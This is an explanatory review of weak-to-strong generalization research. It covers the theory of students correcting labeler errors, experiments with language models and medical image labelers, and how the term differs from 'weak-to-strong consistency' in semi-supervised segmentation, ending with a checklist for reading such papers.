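A student finds it hard to copy a wrong label when similar inputs, such as slightly altered versions of a photo or paraphrases of a text, have correct labels. If the student makes the same prediction for similar inputs, it can match the wrong label only by getting the correctly labeled inputs wrong, which raises its training loss.

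The theorem looks at one true class at a time, for example all the patches that really show water and that the teacher has labeled. It gives the limit

err(f, y) ≤ 2α/(1 − 2α) · r + err(f, ỹ) + α(1 − 3c/2)

where

- f is the student, and err(f, y) is the share of these inputs that it gets wrong;
- err(f, ỹ) is the share on which it disagrees with the teacher's labels;
- α is the share that the teacher labeled wrongly, which must be below one half;
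- r is the share on which the student is not robust, meaning that it gives at least one neighbour a different answer;
- c measures expansion. Take any large group of correctly labeled inputs on which the student is right and robust. If the group makes up a fraction g of all the correctly labeled inputs, more than c · g of the mislabeled inputs must have a neighbour in it.

The student must also fit the labels fairly well. The share of inputs on which it disagrees with the labels or is not robust must be at most (1 − α + 3cα)/4.

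Suppose there are 100 water patches, c is 0.9 and r is 0, and the teacher labels 80 patches correctly and calls the other 20 "duck". If the student gets all 80 right, at least 18 of the 20 mislabeled patches have a neighbour among them, and the student has to call those 18 "water" too. It then disagrees with 18 labels and is wrong on only 2 patches. The formula limits the student's error to 0.18 + 0.2 × (1 − 1.35) = 0.11. This is higher than the 0.02 in the example because the formula also has to hold for students that get some of the 80 wrong, but it is well below the teacher's error of 0.20. Without the neighbours, the best available limit would be 0.18 + 0.20 = 0.38.

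If c is 0, the mislabeled patches have no correctly labeled neighbours, as when reflections resemble only other reflections. The student can then copy all 20 errors, which is consistent with the formula. So whether a student can correct a systematic error depends on whether the mislabeled inputs lie among correctly labeled ones or in a cluster of their own.

Earlier theories of this kind required a student that gives every neighbour the same answer on most inputs. Lang and colleagues also prove a version for students that agree with most neighbours, but it requires a stricter kind of expansion that ignores rare links. The main practical difficulty is that α and c both depend on which labels are wrong, which someone with only weak labels doesn't know.

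### Two words as a labeler

Lang and colleagues tested the theory on IMDb film reviews, using a teacher based on only two words. The teacher labels a review positive if "incredible" appears more often than "horrible", and negative if "horrible" appears more often. It leaves all other reviews unlabeled.

One possible student is a bag-of-words classifier, which gives each word a weight and adds up the weights. It can match every label by putting a large positive weight on "incredible", a large negative weight on "horrible" and zero on every other word. It would then repeat all the teacher's mistakes, and it could only guess on reviews that contain neither word.

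The student was also a linear classifier, but it took its input from SentenceBERT, a pretrained network that turns a text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. No single number in the list stands for "horrible". To fit the rule, the student has to rely partly on what reviews containing that word have in common, which is mostly that the writer disliked the film.

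| | Negative reviews | Positive reviews |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Labels that are wrong (α) | 11% | 33% |
| Measured expansion (c) | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| Student disagrees with the labels | 12% | 29% |
| Limit on the student's error | 5% | 37% |
| Student's actual error | 4% | 35% |
| Student's error on unlabeled reviews | 16% | 29% |

The errors are the highest from five training runs, and the limits come from a tighter version of the theorem. As expected from the limits, the student corrected most of the label errors on negative reviews but made no net correction on positive ones. Among positive reviews, it did better on those without labels than on those with labels it could copy.

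This is encouraging for the theory, but it is only two data points from one dataset. The measured c is also probably too high. Lang and colleagues used language models to write paraphrases as neighbours, and took the smallest expansion they found over many training samples, which may not be the smallest there is. The limits in the table match the formula only if r is 0, so they ignore inconsistency between neighbours.

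### Errors that are easy to copy

The OpenAI researchers behind the original weak-to-strong experiments approached the same question from the other side, by varying how easily the student could copy the supervisor's errors. In one experiment they took the features that a mid-sized model from the GPT-4 family computes for science questions, and trained linear classifiers on them. The supervisor could use only some of the features, while the student could use those and more, so it was always able to reproduce the supervisor exactly. They compared three kinds of label:

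- With the supervisor's own labels, the student gained little. It agreed with the labels much more often than the labels were right.
- With correct labels flipped at random until they were only as accurate as the supervisor's, the student became far more accurate than its labels.
- With a supervisor's labels plus extra random flips, the student returned to roughly the supervisor's own accuracy. Training removed the random errors and kept the supervisor's.

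They then fine-tuned language models on labels that were equally accurate but had different kinds of error. Some labels came from a weak model. Others were correct answers flipped on random questions, the longest questions, the shortest questions, or the questions on which the strong ceiling model was most or least sure. The results varied widely. Students learned the errors on long questions very quickly. With random flips, accuracy often kept rising throughout training. With a weak model's errors, it often rose and then fell, as it had in reward modeling.

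The most extreme test added a sentence to every question that gave the weak model's answer as the speaker's opinion and asked what the student thought, so the student could copy its supervisor just by reading that sentence. Plain fine-tuning recovered 0.2% of the performance gap on average, compared with about 20% in the original tasks. The confidence loss recovered about 5%, compared with about 80% in the original tasks. The weak labels and the student were unchanged, so nearly all the improvement was lost because the errors had become easy to predict.

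### Shortcuts passed from labeler to student

When the answer to every long question is flipped, the labels contain a simple spurious correlation, meaning that they vary with a feature, here question length, that isn't what they are meant to describe. The link between water and the tag "duck" is another. In the invented collection used earlier, adding 100 correctly tagged photos of empty lakes lowered the share of water patches with the tag "duck" from 0.92 to 0.48.

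The remedy fails if the tags come from a weak model that has learned to recognize ducks by the water around them. It tags the 100 empty lakes "duck" as well, and the share rises to 2,200/2,300, or 0.96. These photos would have corrected the error if they had been labeled correctly, but now they strengthen it. Collecting more data can't solve this unless some of the labels come from a labeler that doesn't take the same shortcut.

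The student may still have learned the right distinction, since fine-tuning on weak labels in the OpenAI experiments made correct answers easier to extract from its activations. The researchers relate this to earlier work on spurious cues, in which models fine-tuned on biased labels gave biased answers while the right concept remained easy to extract. Extracting the concept requires some correct labels, though, which could be collected for a small set of photos chosen to include empty lakes and ducks on land.

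### A medical model as the labeler

*From Theory to Decision Rule* (Xu, James and Ryu, 2026) compared a real model's errors with randomly flipped labels on three sets of medical images. The model, BiomedCLIP, was trained on 15 million figures and captions from biomedical articles. It labeled images by matching them to short text descriptions, with no training on the task. Smaller networks then trained on its labels and a few expert labels.

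The three tasks were to detect cancer in patches of lymph-node tissue, to sort photos of skin lesions into eight diagnoses, and to mark 14 kinds of finding, or "no finding", on chest X-rays. The score is AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random positive image above a random negative one, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. For the comparison, Xu and colleagues flipped expert labels at random until they were wrong as often as BiomedCLIP's. The scores below are for students that also had 100 expert labels, and the last column covers every number of expert labels the researchers tried.

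| Images | Wrong labels | BiomedCLIP's labels | Random flips | Difference, all settings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lymph-node tissue | 27.2% | 0.847 | 0.958 | −0.09 to −0.11 |
| Skin lesions | 20.5% | 0.605 | 0.798 | −0.08 to −0.20 |
| Chest X-rays | 28.3% | 0.619 | 0.575 | +0.03 to +0.04 |

On tissue images, random errors did surprisingly little harm. The student scored 0.946 with 50,000 randomly corrupted labels and only 10 expert ones, compared with 0.936 with 1,000 expert labels alone and 0.970 with 5,000. With BiomedCLIP's labels, which were wrong just as often, it scored only about 0.85.

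On the X-rays the order is reversed, for two reasons. First, most findings are rare, so random flips produce mostly false positives. If 20 of 1,000 patients have a finding, flipping 28.3% of the labels leaves about 14 true positives among 277 false ones. With far more images these errors should average out too, but 5,000 were probably too few. Second, Xu and colleagues used BiomedCLIP only to classify each X-ray as normal or abnormal, then copied the result to all 15 labels. These labels are crude but still informative, because an abnormal X-ray is more likely than a normal one to show any particular finding. For edema (fluid in the lungs), BiomedCLIP's labels led to an AUC of 0.799 and random flips to 0.592.

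Copying the answer also reversed the labels for "no finding", because a high score for "abnormal" is evidence against that category. Students trained mostly on the copied labels scored 0.284 on "no finding", far below guessing, although more than half of the X-rays belong to it. When expert labels were scarce, the average over all 15 labels still improved, so the problem was not visible in the average.

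The skin and X-ray labels are therefore weak in form and also come from a weak labeler. For the skin photos, the labeler was asked only whether a lesion was malignant or benign, so even a perfect answer wouldn't distinguish melanoma from another skin cancer. Only the tissue images, for which the full answer is yes or no, allow a clean comparison between a model's errors and random ones.

### Six students and one ceiling

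If BiomedCLIP's errors limit its students, a larger student shouldn't help much. Xu and colleagues tested six networks on the tissue images, and the table shows each one's best score with BiomedCLIP's labels and at most 50 expert labels.

| Student | Parameters | Best AUC |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DenseNet-121 | 8 million | 0.857 |
| DenseNet-169 | 14 million | 0.841 |
| DenseNet-201 | 20 million | 0.845 |
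| ResNet-50 | 25 million | 0.843 |
| DenseNet-264 (no pretraining) | 33 million | 0.849 |
| ConvNeXt-Base | 89 million | 0.865 |

BiomedCLIP's own AUC was 0.84. The largest student did best, but its lead is small, and the smallest student came second.

Students trained with these labels all score about the same, so the labels help only when there are few expert labels. With 10 expert labels, adding 50,000 from BiomedCLIP raised DenseNet-121's score from 0.579 to 0.846. With 100 expert labels, adding them lowered the score from 0.868 to 0.851, and with 5,000 it lowered the score from 0.970 to 0.874. The extra labels began to lower scores at 20 to 50 expert labels for skin lesions and at 250 to 500 for X-rays.

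Keeping only BiomedCLIP's more confident labels on the tissue images raised label accuracy from 72.8% to 83.6% but discarded about half of the labels. This slightly lowered the student's score when it had 20 expert labels or fewer, and raised it by 0.01 to 0.03 with 50 or more.

Xu and colleagues recommend adding a model's labels only if a student trained on expert labels alone scores below the ceiling set by the model's labels. The rule correctly predicted whether adding them would help or hurt in 39 of 42 settings, and the three misses were too small to distinguish from chance. This success is less surprising than it sounds, because they estimated the ceiling by training a student almost entirely on the model's labels, which already measures most of what the rule is supposed to predict. The rule also needs enough expert labels for validation. With only 10 or 20, the decision on skin lesions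 sometimes changed from one training run to the next.

### Why some students escape the ceiling

The OpenAI students beat their supervisors in nearly every case, but these students hardly did. Although BiomedCLIP is much larger than any of its students, it counts as a weak labeler under the labeler question, because DenseNet-121 scores 0.970 after training on 5,000 expert labels. If we take that score as the strong ceiling, the student trained on BiomedCLIP's labels recovered about 5% of the gap between BiomedCLIP and that ceiling, compared with more than 20% for plain fine-tuning on language tasks.

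Xu and colleagues argue that, with unlimited weak labels, any student that can represent the labeler ends up with the labeler's score. The OpenAI researchers expected the same. So the difference between the two results must come from what happens when the number of weak labels is finite.

The number of weak labels doesn't seem to explain it. With 10 expert labels, the tissue student scored 0.830 using 1,000 labels from BiomedCLIP, 0.835 using 5,000 and 0.846 using 50,000. It was already close to the ceiling at 1,000 labels and never rose much above it.

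Pretraining is the more likely explanation. In the OpenAI experiments the student had better pretraining than the labeler, while in the tissue experiment only the labeler had relevant pretraining. The tissue students were pretrained on ordinary photos from ImageNet or, in one case, not pretrained at all, and the student without pretraining scored about the same as the others. Such students have to learn what cancer looks like from the labels, errors included. In terms of the correction theorem, nothing in their pretraining would lead them to place a mislabeled patch near correctly labeled ones that a pathologist would call similar. Xu and colleagues didn't try a student pretrained on tissue images, which would test this directly.

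### How the amount of data matters

Oh, Song and Yun (2025), in *From Linear to Nonlinear*, prove that a student can become more accurate than its teacher without pretraining, provided that the teacher's errors have the right structure. Each input is a simplified photo with three patches, two containing evidence about the class and one containing random noise. Some evidence is easy, like a duck's head, and some is hard, like its tail. Hard evidence can take opposite forms, such as a light tail or a dark one. The teacher is a linear model that adds up the evidence, so if light tails count towards "duck", dark tails count against it. It can recognize heads but does no better than chance when a photo shows only tails.

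The student is a small nonlinear network that can learn both kinds of tail. It learns what they look like from photos that show both a head and a tail, which the teacher labels correctly using the head. The student can then classify photos in which the teacher was guessing.

The number of examples decides whether this works. When data is scarce and the student trains until it fits every label, the outcome depends on

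n · p² · h⁴ / (s⁴ · d)

where n is the number of examples the student sees, p the share that contain both easy and hard evidence, h the strength of the hard evidence, s the strength of the noise and d the number of dimensions. Above one constant the student learns the hard evidence, and below another it keeps a sizeable share of the teacher's error. In a simulation with a teacher that was 85.1% accurate, the quantity was about 0.5 for 75 examples and 13.5 for 2,000. The student stayed near the teacher's accuracy in the smaller case and exceeded it in the larger one.

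With 20,000 examples, the student instead became almost perfect early in training, while it still disagreed with the wrong labels. With more training it learned those labels too, and its accuracy fell to about the teacher's level. Oh and colleagues prove the early success but only observe the later decline, which matches the overfitting in the OpenAI experiments.

They found a similar rise and fall on altered images of handwritten digits. The student did worse than its teacher with 500 examples (84.6% against 86.1%), better with 1,000 (88.3% against 85.9%), and only slightly better with 2,500 (86.6% against 85.9%). The spread between runs was one to four points, so these results only weakly support the pattern.

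The theory's setup favors the student in one respect. On photos with only tails, the teacher's labels are no better than coin tosses, so its errors resemble random flips more than they resemble BiomedCLIP's errors. Early stopping helps only if the student learns the truth before it learns the errors. Xu and colleagues stopped training early, using expert labels to choose when, and their students still finished near the labeler's score.

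### Proofs that common methods miss the target

A student that already has the right behaviour can still fail to recover it exactly. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues, 2025) extends the mixture model from the earlier work on label rewriting. The ideal model has the same behaviours as the strong model, such as answering as a pirate or answering plainly, but in different proportions. The weak model's answers show roughly the right proportions but contain its own errors.

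In a regression version of this model, they show that training on weak answers leaves an error that more data can't remove. Their version of weak training balances the weak model's answers against the strong model's original ones, and both are biased. Suppose the right value is 10, the weak answers average 8 and the original ones average 7. Every mixture of the two lies between 7 and 8. If the original answers averaged 14 instead, weighting the weak answers by two thirds would give exactly 10, but finding that weight would require knowing the right value.

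Label refinement, as this rewriting is called, replaces this bias with a smaller one. The strong model has to infer from the weak examples which behaviour is wanted, and it sometimes infers the wrong one. If it chooses "plain" instead of "pirate" 5% of the time, about 5% of the rewritten answers are plain, and with a prompt of fixed length, rewriting more questions doesn't change that share. Adding examples to the prompt can reduce it, since the earlier work found that this kind of confusion shrinks exponentially with the number of examples.

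Somerstep and colleagues also describe an idealized method that does reach the target:

1. Separate the strong model's own answers into its different behaviours.
2. Do the same for the weak model's answers, and measure how often each behaviour occurs.
3. Match each weak behaviour to the most similar strong one.
4. Combine the strong model's version of each behaviour with the weak model's proportions.

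The method uses the weak labels only to choose among behaviours, so errors in the labels don't enter the final answers. It works if the behaviours can be told apart and if the weak version of each one is closer to its own strong version than to that of any other behaviour. Somerstep and colleagues consider it impractical for tasks such as mathematical reasoning, where nobody knows how to list the behaviours.

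They did try a simple version on personas, with GPT-4o-mini as the strong model. They grouped its answers into clusters, found the cluster closest to the weak model's answers, and fine-tuned the strong model on that cluster. It learned the persona without losing accuracy. Plain weak training lowered its accuracy, and refinement transferred the persona only in part. The test was easy because they had built the strong model as a mixture of one wanted and one unwanted persona, which guaranteed that the wanted behaviour would be among the clusters.

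## Where the two have been confused

Many computer vision papers with "weak-to-strong" in the title or abstract don't involve a weak labeler. They come from semi-supervised segmentation, where people have outlined the objects in only some of the photos. In that field, "weak-to-strong consistency" refers to two altered copies of one photo. FixMatch, a method for image classification, popularized the technique in 2020, before the OpenAI paper, and *Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Consistency in Semi-Supervised Semantic Segmentation* (Yang, Qi and colleagues, 2022) applied it to segmentation.

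### Lightly and heavily altered photos

For an unlabeled photo, the method works as follows:

1. Make a lightly altered copy by cropping or flipping the photo. This is the "weak" view.
2. Alter that copy heavily, for example by shifting its colours or pasting in a rectangle from another photo. This is the "strong" view.
3. Run the network on the weak view. Wherever its highest probability reaches a threshold τ, take that category as a pseudo-label, and ignore all other pixels.
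4. Train the network to predict the same categories on the strong view.

The loss for the unlabeled photos is

L = average over pixels of [max(p_w) ≥ τ] · H(p_w, p_s)

where p_w and p_s are the predictions on the weak and strong views, H is cross-entropy, and the bracket is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Suppose τ is 0.95. The duck's breast gets a probability of 0.97 for duck in the weak view, so its pseudo-label is duck. In the strong view, where the colours have shifted, it gets only 0.60, and the loss of −ln 0.60 = 0.51 pushes that probability up. The tail gets 0.80 in the weak view, so it adds nothing to the loss.

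"Weak" and "strong" thus describe how much someone altered the picture. Yang and colleagues use the same network as teacher and student, as FixMatch does, so neither can be more capable. A PGR calculated with the network as its own teacher would always be 0, however much the network had improved. Some versions keep two copies of the network. *Adaptive Spatial Augmentation for Semi-supervised Semantic Segmentation* (Ran, Li and colleagues, 2025) builds on one in which the teacher starts as a copy of the student and then follows a running average of the student's weights. *A Robust Semantic Segmentation Pipeline for the CVPR 2026 8th UG2+ Challenge* (2026) uses this kind of teacher on unlabeled, visually degraded photos, alongside clean photos with human masks, and still calls the method weak-to-strong.

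Heavy alteration makes a large difference. The table shows Yang and colleagues' mIoU on PASCAL VOC, by the number of photos with human masks.

| Heavy alteration | 92 photos | 366 photos | 1,464 photos |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 39.5 | 65.5 | 74.6 |
| Pasted rectangles | 56.7 | 71.9 | 78.3 |
| Pasted rectangles and colour changes | 63.9 | 75.5 | 79.2 |

With 92 labeled photos and no heavy alteration, the network did worse than networks trained on those photos alone, which scored 44.0 or 45.1 depending on their size. It was learning from its own predictions on the same picture, which mostly made it more confident in them.

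The method in that first row is close to one from the OpenAI experiments. The second term of the confidence loss also trains the student on its own rounded answers, and Burns and colleagues relate it to entropy minimization, a standard technique in semi-supervised learning. So the two fields share a technique, although the common name "weak-to-strong" seems to be a coincidence. The low score in the first row doesn't show that the confidence loss should fail, because the OpenAI students had much more pretraining and a weak label for every example.

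### What "weak" describes

Vision researchers usually keep semi-supervised and weakly supervised learning apart. *Is the medical image segmentation problem solved?* (Xu, Udupa and colleagues, 2025), a survey of medical imaging, uses "semi-supervised" for a small set of full labels plus many unlabeled images, and "weakly supervised" for less detailed labels, such as tags, boxes and scribbles. But some general introductions to machine learning treat "weak supervision" as another name for semi-supervised learning. A training set of 92 careful outlines and thousands of unlabeled photos would count as weak supervision in those introductions but not in the survey.

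Robinson, Jegelka and Sra (2020), in *Strength from Weakness*, use "weak" more broadly. They define weak labels as any plentiful labels related to the task, and strong labels as a few labels for the task itself. Their examples of weak labels include hashtags, labels that name the objects in a photo without locating them, and labels from medical students instead of doctors. A hashtag and a medical student's diagnosis are weak for different reasons, but the difference doesn't matter for their theory because the weak labels are never the final target. Their method first trains a network to predict the weak labels, then uses the learned features to fit a predictor for the strong labels.

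They prove that weak labels can speed up learning. Normally the excess error, meaning the error above the best achievable, shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of strong labels. With enough weak labels it shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n, so quadrupling the strong labels cuts it to about a quarter instead of a half. In the standard case, where the weak labels are categories, the number of weak labels has to grow as n², which means sixteenfold when the strong labels quadruple. The proof assumes that some set of features suits both tasks. The result offers little help to someone who has only weak labels, as the student does in weak-to-strong generalization.

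"Weak" doesn't always mean cheap, either. *Box for Mask and Mask for Box* (2024) studies how to train an object detector from semantic masks and calls this a weakly supervised problem, although such masks cost more to draw than boxes. A semantic mask merges touching objects. If two ducks of equal size float side by side, touching, the tight box around the merged region is twice as large as the box around either duck. Its IoU with each true box is 0.5, and PASCAL VOC requires more than 0.5, so a detector that predicted the merged box would miss both ducks.

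| Use | What is weak | What is strong | Ground truth in training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Segmentation from tags or boxes | The format of the label | A full mask | None for the target task, in principle |
| Robinson and colleagues | Plentiful related labels | Labels for the task itself | A few labels |
| Weak-to-strong consistency | A light alteration of a photo | A heavy alteration | Masks for some photos |
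| Burns and colleagues | The labeler | The student | None for the student |

A paper's field doesn't determine which meaning of "weak" it uses. Guo and colleagues work on image classifiers, but they use the word as the OpenAI researchers do, because they are trying to solve the problem of inaccurate labels from a weak model.

### A special type of weakly supervised learning

Burns and colleagues classify their problem as a special type of weakly supervised learning, by which they mean learning from unreliable labels. This is correct under Zhou's scheme, which counts it as inaccurate supervision, but it misleads readers who know weak supervision from segmentation, where the typical label is a correct tag that leaves out the object's outline. The language, chess and reward modeling experiments by Burns and colleagues use no labels of that kind.

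The classification also leaves out what is distinctive about weak-to-strong generalization. Zhou's types do not depend on the student, so labels with 20% errors are inaccurate supervision whether the student is a tiny network or GPT-4. Burns and colleagues add the missing part when they contrast their work with research on biased training data. Most of that research deals with known biases, such as poor results for a minority group, whereas nobody can list a weak supervisor's biases in advance.

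Supervising a stronger model needn't involve inaccurate labels. Burns and colleagues describe a variant in which the supervisor labels easy examples reliably and leaves the hard ones unlabeled, which Zhou would call incomplete supervision. A person who can tell that a long program crashed, but not which line is at fault, gives inexact supervision. Here the vision literature on bags and instances applies, because the label, like a photo tag, describes the whole without locating the relevant part.

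### Citations across the two fields

Papers that openly cite results from one field as evidence for the other are hard to find. The closest cases are mostly loose remarks about related work.

In an appendix, Somerstep and colleagues place their paper on label rewriting within weakly supervised learning, write that "the labels might be coarse or corrupted by noise", and point to multiple-instance learning as the field that studies coarse labels. Their own model has no coarse labels, because the weak model gives complete answers that are either biased in a consistent direction or have extra noise. For example, a pirate-style reply that names the wrong actor is still a complete answer. The remark doesn't weaken their argument, since they borrow no result from multiple-instance learning.

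Their main text distinguishes the two more carefully. They prove that plain training on weak answers has a limited benefit, in contrast to earlier work on weak supervision and self-training. They attribute the difference to their setup, in which the student has only one teacher and its outputs vary continuously instead of falling into the well-separated groups that self-training often relies on.

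*Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens* (2024) presents semi-supervised learning, weak supervision and self-training as fields that grew out of a single idea. The work it cites for weak supervision is about combining several unreliable sources of labels. That is reasonably close to weak-to-strong generalization, but it is not what "weak supervision" means in segmentation surveys.

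The clearest misuse is narrower and concerns coverage expansion, one of two effects in Lang and colleagues' theory. Coverage expansion means that the student does well on inputs the teacher left unlabeled. Bai and colleagues, who trained a nucleus segmenter on masks from SAM, claim evidence for both effects. For coverage expansion, they point out that their student beat SAM on 100 tiles the student had not trained on. But SAM labeled those tiles too, so the result shows that the student works on new tiles from the same slice, which is ordinary generalization.

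### "Segmenters beat their labels, so strong models will outgrow weak supervisors"

Nobody in these papers states this argument in full, but it is an easy one to make from the two literatures. It has two premises:

- Segmenters trained on weak labels end up better than those labels.
- Weak labels in segmentation are like the labels of a weak supervisor.

The conclusion is that a strong model will end up better than its supervisor.

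The second premise fails for correct tags. The true mask of the duck is consistent with both the tag "duck" and the tight box, so a segmenter can become perfect without contradicting either label. The weak model's mask is wrong on 3 of 16 patches, so a student trained on it can improve only by departing from its training labels, which the loss penalizes. The first premise also has a problem, because a tag has no segmentation score to beat.

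Someone who tags a photo can also outline the object in it and easily tell whether the finished mask is good. The OpenAI experiments simulate a situation where people can neither do the task nor judge the result.

Much of the improvement in segmentation also comes from information that the labels don't contain, such as colour edges, typical shapes or another model's masks. Bai and colleagues call their cleanup and augmentation steps "the unsung but crucial enabler of weak to strong generalization". These steps worked because people knew what a correct answer looks like. A person supervising a model on a task beyond their own ability may know little about this, or be wrong about it.

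In the 2021 pseudo-mask pipeline, the researchers also relied on ground truth. They used scores on human masks to set the background threshold and to decide how often to relabel the photos. A supervisor who can't produce correct answers can't tune a method that way.

Even so, training a segmenter on pseudo-masks made from tags is a real teacher-student case, whatever the original label was. In the same 2021 pipeline, the segmenter scored a few points higher than its pseudo-masks, so its predictions must have differed from some of them. This supports the claim that a student can correct some of a teacher's errors.

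The result doesn't support "will outgrow", because the gain was small and may not carry over to a wider gap in ability. *Co-Supervised Learning* (2024) tested different gaps with image classifiers, using versions of AlexNet trained for different lengths of time as supervisors and a student with a ceiling of 74%. The PGR was substantial when the supervisor was close to that ceiling and fell steadily as the supervisor got worse. The highest values deserve little weight because PGR is least reliable when the gap is small, but the decline still counts against the inference. Weaker supervisors also gave a lower PGR on language tasks, although larger students raised it. For a claim about strong models, these direct experiments are better evidence than any segmentation score.

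### "Pretrained models know the concept, so tags are enough"

One confusion comes from applying an argument about language models to vision. Burns and colleagues write that the supervisor only has to "elicit what the strong model already knows". By the same reasoning, a network pretrained on millions of photos has surely learned what a duck is, so the tag "duck" should be enough to make it outline one.

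The argument requires that the pretrained network have the right distinction and that the labels pick it out from all the others the network has. Tags fall short on the second requirement. In the example from the work on ill-posed localization, the concepts "duck", "lake" and "duck on a lake" fit the tags equally well, so the tags don't favor "duck" even if the network has all three concepts. Richer pretraining can even add more concepts that fit the tags.

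A flawed mask does much better. The weak model's mask of the duck photo still separates the three concepts clearly:

| Concept | Patches that disagree with the weak model's mask | Fits the tag? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The duck | 3 of 16 | Yes |
| The duck and the lake together | 10 of 16 | Yes |
| The lake | 13 of 16 | Yes |

A student that chose the familiar concept closest to the mask would choose the duck. The OpenAI language results rely on labels like this, which are often wrong but address the student's exact task. Those results don't show that a correct label for a different, easier task would work as well.

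The first requirement can fail too, because a model that recognizes a category may be unable to outline the objects in it. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues use CLIP only to recognize categories, and they report that SAM, which traces the outlines, does poorly without bounding boxes.

However, pretraining can supply some of the missing detail without any human masks. *Exploring Simple Open-Vocabulary Semantic Segmentation* (2024) uses a network pretrained with DINO to compute features for each part of an image, then groups similar parts with K-means, a standard clustering method. The groups become pseudo-masks without names. A segmentation model then learns outlines from these masks and names from the text that accompanies each image.

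For the duck photo, suppose the clustering finds the duck, the water and a clump of reeds. Pretraining has then reduced the 65,535 possible masks to the 2³ − 1 = 7 combinations of these groups. But if ducks, water and reeds always appear together, a tag still doesn't determine which of the seven is correct. Photos of empty lakes would help, as before, and so would captions that mention the water separately.

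A model that has also learned the names, such as CLIP, can settle this last question. When pretraining supplies both the outline and the name, as in Ravanbakhsh and colleagues' pipeline, the tags are enough only because they are unnecessary, and the result should be credited to the supervision used in pretraining.

### Hidden ground truth in both fields

Both fields describe training without ground truth for the task, and in both it enters by other routes.

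| Stage | Segmentation and localization from weak labels | Weak-to-strong experiments |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pretraining | Human class labels, boxes or masks from other datasets | Text in which people answer similar questions |
| Making the labels | Thresholds set with the help of human masks | A small model fine-tuned on ground truth |
| Choosing a method | Scores on validation images, sometimes on test images | Repeated scoring against ground truth |
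| Deciding when to stop | Validation scores | Ground-truth early stopping, reported as "cheating" |

Burns and colleagues disclose most of this. They say they checked results against ground truth many times while developing their methods, and held out GPT-4 and about half of the language tasks throughout the project as a safeguard. They also warn that their best accuracies during training may be slightly too high, because picking the best of several noisy measurements tends to overestimate accuracy.

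Ground truth can also be part of the weak labels. *DC-W2S* (Chan, Hajiramezanali and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to score the steps of biological reasoning, for questions such as whether switching off one gene in a type of cell affects the activity of another. Having experts check each step is too expensive, so language models do it. Some judge the steps directly, while others try to finish the solution from a given step, as in Math-Shepherd. A majority vote decides the label. Chan and colleagues call this weak-to-strong training, and the step labels do contain errors.

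But every judge sees the correct final answer, and attempts to finish a solution count as successes only if they reach it. In the terms of the two-question test, this answer is a label weak in form, because it is correct but doesn't locate the faulty step. The language models turn it into full-format labels that contain mistakes. A person supervising a model on problems nobody has solved would have no known answer to use. The method also has a problem with yes-or-no questions, because an attempt that guessed at random would be right half the time, and one half is the cut-off for marking a step as correct.

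Hidden ground truth matters for different reasons in the two fields. In segmentation, the problem is mainly that papers don't count the labels they use. Someone who wants a duck segmenter can always outline a hundred ducks, so the remedy is to count those labels and compare the method with a network trained directly on them. Choe and colleagues made this comparison for localization, and the directly trained network did better.

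Burns and colleagues note that nobody will have correct labels for tasks that people can't evaluate, and their weak-to-strong work uses such labels only for research and scoring. A method that needs 50 correct labels to choose a stopping point needs few by the standards of segmentation, but nobody could apply it to tasks that people can't evaluate unless the stopping point carried over from easier ones. Counting the labels doesn't solve that problem. Researchers would have to show that the method still works with settings chosen on other tasks.

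### What to check in a paper that says "weak"

- Find the noun that "weak" belongs to. It may be the label's format, the labeler, an alteration of the input, or the number of labels.
- Ask whether a perfect output would contradict any of the training labels. If it wouldn't, the paper says little about overcoming a supervisor's errors.
- List the pretrained models and hand-written rules in the pipeline, and what supervision each of them contains.
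- Look up which labels the researchers used to choose thresholds, stopping points and the final version of the method.
- Check what "better" compares with. It could be the labels, the teacher, the student before training, or a network trained directly on the few correct labels available.
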